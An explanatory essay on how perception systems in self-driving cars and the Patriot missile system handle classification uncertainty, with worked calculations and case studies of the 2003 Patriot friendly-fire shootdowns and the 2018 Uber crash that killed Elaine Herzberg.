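# How Uncertainty About Perception and Classification Is Handled in Autonomous System Safety, and How It Fails

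## What a perception system reports, and how it can be wrong without knowing it

A perception system is the set of sensors and software that an autonomous vehicle, aircraft or weapon uses to turn raw signals into a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a speed. That list is the machine's only information about its surroundings when it steers, brakes or fires. The list will sometimes be wrong, because fog hides a car, a shadow looks like a kerb, or an object appears that wasn't in the training data. Most perception software therefore gives each entry a score between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the entry is to be right. A wrong entry with a high score is dangerous because nothing then triggers a slowdown or a handover to a human.

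*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual software of a driverless car as four components in a row: perception, prediction of what others will do, planning, and control. Some newer designs, such as *SUPER-AD* (2025), train these parts together as one network, which blurs the boundaries between them. But where information is lost is still easiest to see in the four-component design.

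### One object, from signal to brakes

Suppose a car is doing 50 km/h at dusk. Forty-two metres ahead, someone on a kick scooter is heading for the road from the right.

The car's cameras record light, its radar records radio echoes, and its lidar times the reflections of laser pulses to measure distance. Software cannot recover what these sensors miss because it is hidden behind a parked van, out of range, or between two laser beams. From the sensor data, software picks out a cluster of pixels or laser points and proposes that it is an object. Autoware, an open-source driving system, gives each entry in its object list a probability that the object exists, along with its type, shape and motion. Developers commonly set a minimum for such a probability, and the software drops candidates below it from the list. An object can also disappear when sensors disagree. Madala and Do (2021), in *Resolving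 Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles*, imagine a vehicle whose designers ranked cameras above lidar. When the lidar detects a pedestrian but the cameras miss her, the software ignores her.

Classification assigns the object to one of a fixed set of types. ROS's *ObjectClassification*, a message format from an open-source robotics toolkit, has twelve types, including car, bicycle, pedestrian, animal and "unknown", but none for a scooter rider. A neural network classifier produces a raw number for each type. A formula called softmax then turns these numbers into shares that add up to one by raising *e* to each number and dividing each result by their sum. In an invented example with three types, raw numbers of 2.0 for pedestrian, 1.6 for bicycle and 0.7 for unknown give shares of 0.51, 0.35 and 0.14.

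Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021) point out in *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* that prediction software typically takes only the most likely type and discards the rest, even when the perception system supplies a probability for every type. The scooter rider is then passed on as "pedestrian", exactly as an object with a score of 0.99 would be. The Autoware Foundation's *autoware_object_recognition_utils*, a library that perception and planning share, includes a function for selecting a type by its probability.

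A single sighting gives an object's position but not its speed. The software needs a track, a record linking successive sightings of the same object, to estimate speed. Under the ROS definitions, a detected object has a valid position and shape, but only a tracked object should also have a valid speed and acceleration. If the software fails to link two sightings, it starts a new track with no history.

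The prediction software estimates a path from the track and the label, so a wrong label can do harm. Ivanovic and colleagues labelled every object in one scene as certainly a pedestrian in their model's input, and the model predicted walking pace for all of them, including the cars. Suppose the scooter rider is 12 metres from the car's lane, moving at 4 metres per second, and will reach the crossing point at the same time as the car, in about three seconds. A walker would cover about 4 metres in that time and still be well clear of the lane. If the pedestrian label outweighs the measured speed, the planner finds no conflict and the car does not brake.

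In recordings that the ride-hailing company Lyft made in Palo Alto, Ivanovic and colleagues found that the software changed its most likely label for 2.1 per cent of all objects while the car was observing them. Most of these switches were to or from "unknown", but about 14,500 objects went from one named type to another. In one case, a pedestrian was waiting to cross beside the vehicle, and the software labelled them a car. Real objects do not change type, so at least one label in each of those 14,500 cases was wrong. The errors also lasted, so taking a majority vote over half a second corrected only 1 to 3 per cent of the switches.

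The same researchers tested whether using the discarded scores improves forecasts. On recordings from Tokyo, they compared a model that received all the class scores with a version that received only the top label. With all the scores, the average error of a three-second forecast fell from 0.69 to 0.65 metres, and the forecasts gave clearly more probability to the paths that objects actually took. The average improvement is small, but the top label was right about 97 per cent of the time, and the benefit ought to come from the remaining cases. Shah and colleagues later tested the all-scores model in a simulated car against an older model that ignores the scores. With eight-second forecasts, it reached 0.79 on the simulator's overall scale, compared with 0.55 for the older model. However, the simulator supplies no class scores, so the advantage came from how the model had learned and doesn't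 show whether passing on uncertainty during a drive helps.

Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues (2021) observe in *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* that most prediction methods also take the likeliest values for position and speed as given, and often produce overconfident forecasts as a result. Ignoring uncertainty doesn't always make the system less safe, though. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) criticises existing research for measuring how uncertain perception is without asking whether resolving the uncertainty would change the plan. The plan rarely depends on whether a parked vehicle is a car or a small truck, but it can depend heavily on whether a person at the roadside is walking or riding.

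### Three kinds of uncertainty

Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, two researchers at the car-parts maker Bosch, sort uncertainty by where it comes from.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or noise in the situation. A man standing at the kerb looking at his phone may or may not step out. Ten million more recordings of men at kerbs would give a better estimate of how likely he is to step out, but they would not settle whether he will.

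Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge that someone could gather. A developer with few recordings of snowy streets cannot say how well the software finds pedestrians in snow. Recording more drives in snow reduces that uncertainty.

Ontological uncertainty is the possibility that the world contains something the model does not represent. For example, a classifier built only for cars and pedestrians has no correct label for a deer on the road. More pictures of cars will not help, so a developer has to identify the gap and add deer as a class. A catch-all class such as "unknown" helps a little because it tells the planner that an object is there, but not how the object will move.

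Gansch and Adee work through an example of such a camera with made-up probabilities. Of the objects it meets, 60 per cent are cars, 30 per cent are pedestrians and 10 per cent are something else. The camera reports "none" for 4.5 per cent of the cars and pedestrians and for 70 per cent of the other things. So out of every 100 objects, it reports "none" for about 4 cars or pedestrians and 7 other things. When this camera reports "none" for a real object, the object is therefore more likely to be something the designers left out of the model than a car or pedestrian. A real developer does not know what percentage of objects fall outside the model. Gansch and Adee also concede that the border between epistemic and ontological uncertainty is blurred. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that epistemic uncertainty concerns how accurate a model is, and ontological uncertainty concerns whether it is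 the right model.

### A low score is not the same as an untested situation

The software computes a confidence score during the drive, but that score does not necessarily reflect whether the developers have tested the system in similar situations.

A classifier's confidence score does not show whether engineers have anticipated a scene. They may have tested a cyclist in heavy rain hundreds of times and know that the score drops to 0.4 and that the car slows down when it does. The score is low even though the engineers understand the scene. If nobody on the team has thought of a pedestrian in a reflective costume, an example from Madala and Do, the classifier might still return "pedestrian" at 0.95, since trained models often cope with things outside their training data. It might also return "vehicle" at 0.95. The engineers could not tell from either result that they had overlooked this case.

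Some uncertainty in a perception system arises before the car ever drives. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) traces seven sources of uncertainty, starting with the definition of the thing to be perceived. It describes a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider, which leaves unclear whether someone halfway out of a taxi counts. The people who label training images may decide this differently, or may all make the same mistake. A model that learns from a consistent mistake can repeat it with a high confidence score. Other sources include training scenes that leave out some of the intended operating conditions, and sensors that sit at a slightly different angle on the road than in development.

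### What a score of 0.9 should mean

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If the software gives 1,000 labels a score of 0.9 and 900 are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 700 are right, it is overconfident.

Confidence scores can match accuracy across a batch of labels but not within parts of it. Suppose a system gives 1,000 labels a score of 0.9 each. It made 800 in daytime, of which 760 are right, and 200 at night, of which 140 are right. In total, 900 are right, so calibration looks perfect, but only 70 per cent of the night labels are right.

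*Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* (Aravantinos and Schlicht, 2020) explains why neural networks tend towards overconfidence. During training, the target for each image is 1 for the correct type and 0 for all others, and the network is rewarded for getting close to it. The target is never "0.6 pedestrian, 0.4 bicycle", even for a blurred shape that people would argue about. The Lyft recordings fit this explanation. The top type's score averaged above 0.9, and nearly all the scores were close to certainty, even though Ivanovic and colleagues counted many switched labels in the same data. Rescaling the raw numbers after training helps somewhat, according to Aravantinos and Schlicht, but experiments with unfamiliar inputs are a harder test.

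### Moving the threshold

Even with a well-calibrated score, someone has to choose the value at which the vehicle reacts. That choice trades false alarms, where the car reacts to a hazard that is not there, against missed detections, where it fails to react to a real one. In an invented example, the sensors pick up something ahead on 1,000 occasions. On 100 of them it is a real obstacle, and on the other 900 it is steam, a plastic bag or a sign above the road.

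| Brake if the score is above | Obstacles braked for | Missed detections | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80 | 20 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 5 | 60 |
| 0.2 | 99 | 1 | 270 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 catches 15 more obstacles but causes 51 more needless stops. Lowering it again to 0.2 catches four more obstacles but causes another 210 needless stops, and at that setting nearly three in four stops are needless. Needless stops also hurt people when the driver behind does not react in time. Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other, and reducing both takes better sensors or better software. Developers can still set different limits for different mistakes. Aravantinos and Schlicht recommend treating "missed a pedestrian" and "missed a bicycle" as separate faults, each with its own requirement.

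Shah and colleagues looked for a similar trade-off in their simulator. Their planner keeps the car out of a zone around each predicted position, and the zone grows with the uncertainty of the forecast. When they cut the stated variance to a quarter of its normal value, the car covered 70 per cent of an expert driver's distance, up from 60, while the average time to collision fell from 3.2 to 2.3 seconds. This is weak evidence for the trade-off, though the arithmetic already makes it clear, because the margins of error overlap on both measures and raising the variance above normal did not increase the time to collision.

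### Who is driving, where, and what counts as a fault

Developers can also avoid some uncertainty by limiting the conditions in which a system drives. The operational design domain, or ODD, specifies the conditions (roads, weather, speeds, light) in which the system is designed to work. A company that leaves snow out of the ODD need not show that its cars' perception works in snow. But it still needs a way to keep the cars off the road when snow falls or to have them detect it, which again depends on perception.

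How much an error matters depends on whether a human is watching. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the commonly used levels of automation, and the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), adopts them in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. A Level 2 system can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must stay fully engaged and is supposed to catch what the system misses. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems (ADS), which perform the whole driving task. At Level 3, a human must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no such human inside its ODD, and a Level 5 system could drive anywhere.

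Most American cases involve two federal agencies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable causes of accidents and recommends changes but cannot enforce them, as it explained in a letter to a car owner (NTSB, 2025). NHTSA can investigate a suspected safety defect, and the investigation may lead to a recall, according to its *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*.

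Traditional safety engineering developed around broken parts, such as a corroded wire or a failed chip. Engineers estimate how often a part fails by running many copies for a long time. A perception system can cause a crash even when every part works, because its design is inadequate for the situation. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers inadequate design. Ordinary software errors are repeatable, so engineers can reproduce and fix them, but this is harder with neural networks. Aravantinos and Schlicht note that a network may detect a pedestrian in one image and miss the same pedestrian in an otherwise identical image where the person stands in a slightly different place.

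## The Patriot missile battery that shot down a British Tornado, 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that entered service in the early 1980s. A battery consists of a radar, launchers and a control van where the crew sit. Its software tracks the objects the radar detects and classifies each one, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (a missile that homes in on radar signals). In semi-automatic mode, a human must approve a launch, while in automatic mode the battery fires unless a human stops it.

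During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The software classified tracks using fixed criteria written by engineers, so dangerous misclassification can occur without a neural network.

### The loss of ZG710

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornado jets were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises an RAF Board of Inquiry's findings on the second aircraft.

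The pilot of Tornado ZG710 had just begun his descent. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a radio challenge that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically, but received no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The interceptor hit the Tornado at about 5,500 metres and killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

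Accounts of the time available differ. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army Research Laboratory report on human factors in the system's development, gives less than 10 seconds. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, gives three minutes from the labelling of the aircraft to its destruction, which includes the interceptor's flight. The Board's figure is probably the best for the decision, because its investigators had the Tornado's data recorder and statements from American witnesses. Hawley mentions the 10 seconds in passing, in a sentence about ballistic missiles.

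The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they had no data link showing the wider airspace. According to The Cove, the other Tornado had a working transponder. If the crew had known that the two jets were flying as a pair, they might well have overridden the label. The Board also thought that more information would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

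Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war, according to a review of the system's performance by the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense. But batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, so labeling the track as one brought it under a rule that allowed the crew to fire.

### Criteria for every missile in the world

The Patriot computer compared each track with programmed criteria for its flight profile, such as speed, altitude and angle of descent, and for other characteristics, including whether it had answered the IFF signal. Under criteria of this kind, a track that barely qualifies gets the same label as one that fits perfectly. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) calls such algorithms "brittle" because they cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

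The criteria were very broad because the engineers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. To illustrate with invented numbers, if such missiles descended at 200 to 1,000 metres per second but Iraq's only type descended at 600 to 800, a jet descending at 230 would meet the worldwide criterion but not one based on Iraq's missile. ZG710 met the real criteria as it began its descent, and the Board concluded that they should have been "much tauter", based on the known threat from Iraq.

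With narrower criteria, the software could miss a missile that Iraq had acquired without anyone knowing. Broad criteria, like a low threshold on a car's obstacle detector, reduce missed detections but increase false alarms. They also made the classification depend on a short stretch of flight. The Board found that if the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified ZG710 as its path changed.

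*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, notes that operational tests had already identified the risk that Patriot would mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody had corrected the problem, and operators' training did not cover it.

### What a missing reply shows

The Board concluded that ZG710's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure. Ground crew had checked it before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. Some power failures triggered no cockpit warning, however, and the Board found no firm evidence that the transponder answered any challenge during the mission. Procedures existed for aircraft without working IFF, but a crew could follow them only if they knew about the fault.

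Coalition aircraft used both an encrypted form of IFF, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working. Mode 1 might have helped as a second check, but nobody had loaded the codes. The Board suspected that the poor communications had made it harder for the battery to get them.

A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder is silent too. If 10,000 friendly aircraft and one enemy missile cross a battery's airspace, and IFF fails on 1 per cent of the aircraft, then 100 of the 101 silent objects are friendly. At a 5 per cent failure rate, 500 of 501 are friendly. The Defense Science Board gave no failure rate, but it found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises.

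The missing reply was also one of the criteria for the label "anti-radiation missile," so the crew did not have two independent reasons to fire when they saw the label and then noted that the track had not answered.

### How often a "missile" label is right

Even an accurate classifier's detections are mostly false when the thing it looks for is rare enough. Suppose again that there are 10,000 friendly tracks and one real missile, and that the classifier wrongly labels 0.1 per cent of friendly tracks as missiles and correctly labels a real missile 99 per cent of the time. It would produce about ten false missile labels and at most one correct one. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements of Patriot.

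The classifier will label about 10 friendly tracks as missiles (10,000 × 0.001). It will also label the real missile correctly with a probability of 0.99. The probability that any given "missile" label is right is therefore

0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 10) ≈ 0.09, or about 9 per cent.

Perfect detection of real missiles would barely change this result, but cutting the false classification rate from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent would raise it to about 50 per cent. To make the label trustworthy in crowded friendly airspace, engineers should therefore focus mainly on reducing false alarms.

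A 9 per cent chance of a real missile is still a serious danger to a crew beside the missile's target, so the calculation alone does not prove that they should hold fire. It does show that they badly need other evidence before they shoot, and the crew who fired at ZG710 had few ways to get any.

During the war, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1. It estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot batteries in the field could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure could kill someone.

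Hawley counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units, nine against real ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. This record looks much better than 9 per cent, but it combines two labels, ballistic missile and anti-radiation missile. Only one launch followed the anti-radiation missile label, and it hit a Tornado. One case cannot establish an error rate, and the count leaves out any false labels on which crews did not act.

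False alarms could also cause harm when a Patriot did not fire. Two days after the loss of ZG710, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot thought the radar was an enemy system and destroyed it with a missile. Nobody was hurt. Ding reports that pilots feared flying in airspace that Patriots covered because the radars locked on to them so often.

### The American and British findings

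US Central Command, which ran the war, also investigated the loss of ZG710. It concluded that the Patriot crew fired in perceived self-defence and followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It found no negligence and attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder.

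The British Board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but found that the rules were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing at a misclassified friendly aircraft. It listed eight contributory factors, including the transponder, the classification criteria, the firing doctrine and the training. Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised against generic threats, with little attention to the specific Iraqi threat or to recognising false alarms.

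The Board also criticised arrangements on the aircraft's side. ZG710 had followed the published speeds and heights for its return, but the planners might have chosen a different route if they had taken the Patriot positions into account. The instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF were misleading.

The two findings largely agree on the facts. The Board said that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the launch, so Central Command named a real cause. But if the British had repaired that transponder and changed nothing else, the next aircraft with the same fault would have faced the same criteria, rules and training. The Board's longer list of causes is therefore more useful for preventing another accident.

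### A missile that did not exist

On 2 April 2003, a Patriot interceptor hit Lieutenant Nathan White's US Navy F/A-18 as he flew back from a mission over Iraq, killing him. UPI (2003) reported that White had named avoiding American Patriots as one of his top concerns in his last email home.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. This kept a system in automatic mode from firing until someone had checked the target again. Hawley describes how this safeguard failed when the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. In automatic mode, however, a ready launcher would fire at the track without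 a further command. The director either did not know that the batteries were in this mode or forgot under pressure.

The interceptor used its own seeker as it approached the target. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor hit White's jet, which was nearby. The missile track on 2 April corresponded to no real object, whereas the error that killed the Tornado's crew was the misclassification of a real aircraft, ZG710.

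Central Command's own account is less specific. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports its conclusion that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the F/A-18 for an incoming Iraqi missile. Ding explains that such "ghost tracks" could arise when nearby Patriot radars followed the same aircraft and their pulses interfered. If that happened here, the agreement among the three groups was weaker confirmation than it might seem, because the second battery's picture was not an independent check on the first.

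Unlike the crew in the Tornado case, the soldiers who shot down the Navy jet had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, which cites the published summary of the inquiry. The summary does not explain the misidentification. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair because the board judged with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

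### Why the crews trusted the label

Hawley, an engineering psychologist, had worked with Patriot since the late 1970s. In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air-defence school, asked the Army Research Laboratory to explain what he called operators' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley and his colleagues read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train.

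Hawley reports that operational tests had shown well before the war that the software misclassified tracks, but upgrades had not fully solved the problem, and the findings had not reached training or battle procedures. The Army assumed that operators would catch the errors and never tested whether they could. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 had increased confidence in the system. Crews then developed automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on a machine's recommendations.

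Training made this worse. Army investigators criticised it for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key crew positions. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the sky had "atrophied".

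According to Hawley, engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping a nuclear missile attack at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the airspace is more crowded and tracks are easier to confuse. There are still good reasons for the automation. A heavy missile attack could overwhelm human operators, and the Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. It counted eight of the nine engagements of ballistic missiles as successful and the ninth as probably successful.

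A better crew might not have saved the Tornado. Ding argues that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to override the system. He places more of the blame on how the Army bought and developed the software, with operators' feedback arriving too late to change the design. Hawley's findings partly support him. Hawley doubts that people can reliably supervise a complex automated system when the job is, as Vane described it, "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Human supervisors in self-driving test cars face the same difficulty. Training in false alarms would have given the Patriot crew a reason to doubt the label on ZG710, but they would still have needed a data link or the Mode 1 codes to check it.

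### What changed

The head of RAF Strike Command added three recommendations to the Board's own. The first was that every aircraft should exchange an IFF challenge and reply with a control authority after take-off. The second was that engineers should modify the Tornado so that every type of IFF failure triggered a cockpit warning. The third was to review doctrine to improve liaison and airspace coordination. Work on the recommendations was under way by May 2004.

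After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. The units fired no more missiles in that war. Hawley points out that asking for permission often takes too long when a ballistic missile is incoming, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came. The Air Force still had to authorise every Patriot launch when he wrote in 2017.

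The Army accepted that the system could be wrong, added more oversight of launch decisions and began teaching operators how to question the system's labels. It also developed new software, PDB-6, to address many of the problems from Iraq. But during an operational test of PDB-6, crews again shot at simulated friendly aircraft, and Hawley called such errors "all-too-frequent". The request to release the software to units mostly ignored the human performance problems the test had revealed. A decade later, the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, was evaluating another version, PDB-8, which was intended partly to better identify friendly and enemy aircraft.

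Training did not get much longer, and crews still moved on before they were truly proficient. In Hawley's experience, mistakes like those of 2003 kept occurring in tests of new Patriot software, especially when operators faced unscripted situations they had not trained for.

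## The Uber test car that never settled on what it saw, 2018

Patriot's software gave the Tornado one wrong label, and the crew fired because of it. Fifteen years later, the software in an Uber test car changed its label for a pedestrian at least seven times in under five seconds and never classified the pedestrian correctly.

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. A Volvo XC90 was approaching in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph. Uber's driverless-car division, the Advanced Technologies Group, had fitted the Volvo with its own sensors and automated driving system. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her.

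The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the main account and draws on data the car recorded. The system reported no sensor or software failure during the trip. It drove as designed, so the crash illustrates the kind of hazard ISO 21448 covers.

### The last six seconds

The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away. She was already on the roadway, walking from the car's left to its right. The table condenses the NTSB's timeline. "Next lane" means the lane to the car's left.

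| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, like all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
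| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane: emergency recognised |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane: alert sounds |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software did not predict that Herzberg would be in the car's path. It then classified her as an "other" object partly in the lane and planned to steer around her on the right. This would have worked for a stationary object, but Herzberg was walking to the right, so the plan steered the car towards where she was about to be. Three-tenths of a second later, the manoeuvre was no longer possible, and the software recognised an emergency.

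### How an unknown speed became a speed of zero

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its type. For example, it assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along that lane. This method failed to predict Herzberg's path because of two design rules, and a third could have caused the same failure even if the software had recognised her as a pedestrian.

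When an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, explains that the new prediction depended on the new label. Without the earlier positions, the software had no estimate of Herzberg's speed after each change, and in most cases it predicted that she would stay where she was. This rule could make sense if a new label usually meant that the software had confused two different objects, but the NTSB does not record Uber's reason for it.

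The label "other" had the same effect while it lasted. The software assigned no goal to an object of unknown type, so it treated the object as if it would stay where it was. It counted the object as a possible obstacle only if that position was directly in the car's path.

The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still use their measured speed to predict that they would cross, but only while it continuously detected them and labelled them as pedestrians. It never gave Herzberg that label, and a correct label would have helped only if it had lasted. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. One sentence in the NTSB's final report can be read that way, but the report's analysis states that the system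 could identify pedestrians and only lacked a jaywalking goal to assign them.

When Uber's software lacked a speed for an object, it predicted that the object would not move. It therefore treated the object like one known to be stationary at the side, which needs no reaction. A cautious driver slows down for an object whose speed is unknown because it might be about to enter the lane.

The lost history does not explain everything. The label "bicycle" held from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, which gave the software about a second of usable positions. Visual Expert's *Death By Uber Part 2* uses a walking speed of 6.32 feet per second, at which Herzberg would have moved about two metres sideways in that second. The software still predicted that she would travel along the next lane with the traffic, so it evidently gave more weight to the goal it had assigned to a bicycle than to the movement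 it could measure.

### The evidence in the changing labels

Herzberg was a pedestrian with a bicycle the whole time, so the changing labels were evidence that the classifier could not identify her. Such changes were also unusual, if other software is a guide. In the Lyft recordings that Ivanovic and colleagues studied, only 2.1 per cent of objects ever changed label.

The changing labels were evidence of uncertainty whatever the classifier's confidence scores were. The NTSB's timeline lists no scores, so Uber's classifier may have had low confidence each time or been wrong with high confidence each time. Either way, an engineer could have programmed the system to count the changes and slow the car when the label for an object in the road kept changing. Instead, the prediction software treated each new label as correct and discarded the previous one.

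A car that slowed for every change of label would hardly move. If 50 objects surround it and 2.1 per cent of them change label, about one such object will be in view at any time. Developers would have to limit the rule to objects on or near the road that change label several times. Herzberg met both conditions at least 2.7 seconds before impact.

Another option is to make the forecast less certain. When Ivanovic and colleagues gave every type the same class score in their model, the predicted paths spread over a wider area. In one scene from Tokyo, the perception system had spread a vehicle's scores over many types. Using all the scores instead of only the top label reduced the forecast's average error by 1.9 metres. A wider forecast is a reason for the planner to keep the car farther away. This helps only if the scores reflect how uncertain the classification is, and in the Lyft recordings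 they mostly did not.

*Not All Uncertainty Matters* proposes a test for uncertainty, which is whether resolving it would change what the system should do. By that test, the object's exact type hardly mattered, because the Uber car should have braked for any car, cyclist or pedestrian about to enter its lane. The planner needed a prediction of where the object was going, and a series of lidar positions could have provided that without a label.

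### A second without braking

Once the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it did nothing about it for a second. Uber called this "action suppression".

The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), about 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity. A separate limit of 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³) applied to jerk, the rate at which braking builds up. When a situation required exceeding either limit, the software treated it as an emergency and held back its braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. This delay was also meant to give the operator time to take over, but the operator got no sound or message when it began.

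If the hazard was still there after the one-second delay, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gently, rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe. In Herzberg's case, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced action suppression because it worried that false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. The worry was reasonable, since other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times in the preceding 18 months, although the NTSB does not say in how many of those crashes the test car had braked needlessly. The NTSB accepted that a short delay might be reasonable on technical grounds, but it objected to combining the delay with not braking for a crash that was already unavoidable.

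That restriction is hard to defend as a protection against false alarms. After the extra second of checking, the software had more evidence that the hazard was real. The rule allowed hard braking only when the car could still avoid the hazard, even though a false alarm was possible either way.

### What braking could have achieved

The NTSB's figures allow a rough calculation of what the car could have done in the last 1.2 seconds. Its speed fell from 43.2 to 39 mph in that time because it was already slowing for a planned right turn, so it covered about 22.3 metres. If a car starts at 43.2 mph, which is 19.3 metres per second, and brakes at a constant rate *a* over that distance, its speed *v* at the end is given by

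*v*² = 19.3² − 2 × *a* × 22.3

With *a* at Uber's limit of 7 m/s², *v*² is about 60, so *v* is 7.8 metres per second, or about 17 mph.

The jerk limit makes a big difference to this result. If braking builds up from zero at 5 m/s³, the car has lost only 2.5 × *t*² metres per second of speed after *t* seconds. It would hit Herzberg after about 1.23 seconds, having lost 3.8 metres per second, at about 35 mph and before braking reached the full 7 m/s².

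| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building at 5 m/s³ (Uber's limits at the time) | about 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building at 20 m/s³ (Uber's later jerk limit) | about 23 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | about 17 mph |
| 9 m/s² at once (what the police found the car could do on that road) | stops about 1.5 metres short |

These figures are for a level road and brakes that respond instantly. Real brakes take time to respond, and a delay of one-tenth of a second uses up 1.9 metres, so the car in the last row would probably have touched Herzberg at low speed. The 35 mph figure also leaves out the gentle slowing already under way, and if the braking had added to that, the result would be nearer 30 mph. All the figures depend on Herzberg still being in the way. Braking at 7 m/s² from the start would have delayed the car by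 almost half a second, and she might have walked clear.

Removing action suppression would therefore have achieved little if Uber had kept its jerk limit. Even if the software had been allowed to brake for a crash it could not prevent, the car would have hit Herzberg only 4 to 9 mph more slowly. The one-second delay made the outcome almost certain, because only 3.5 metres remained when it ended, and braking at 7 m/s² from there would have slowed the car to about 37 mph.

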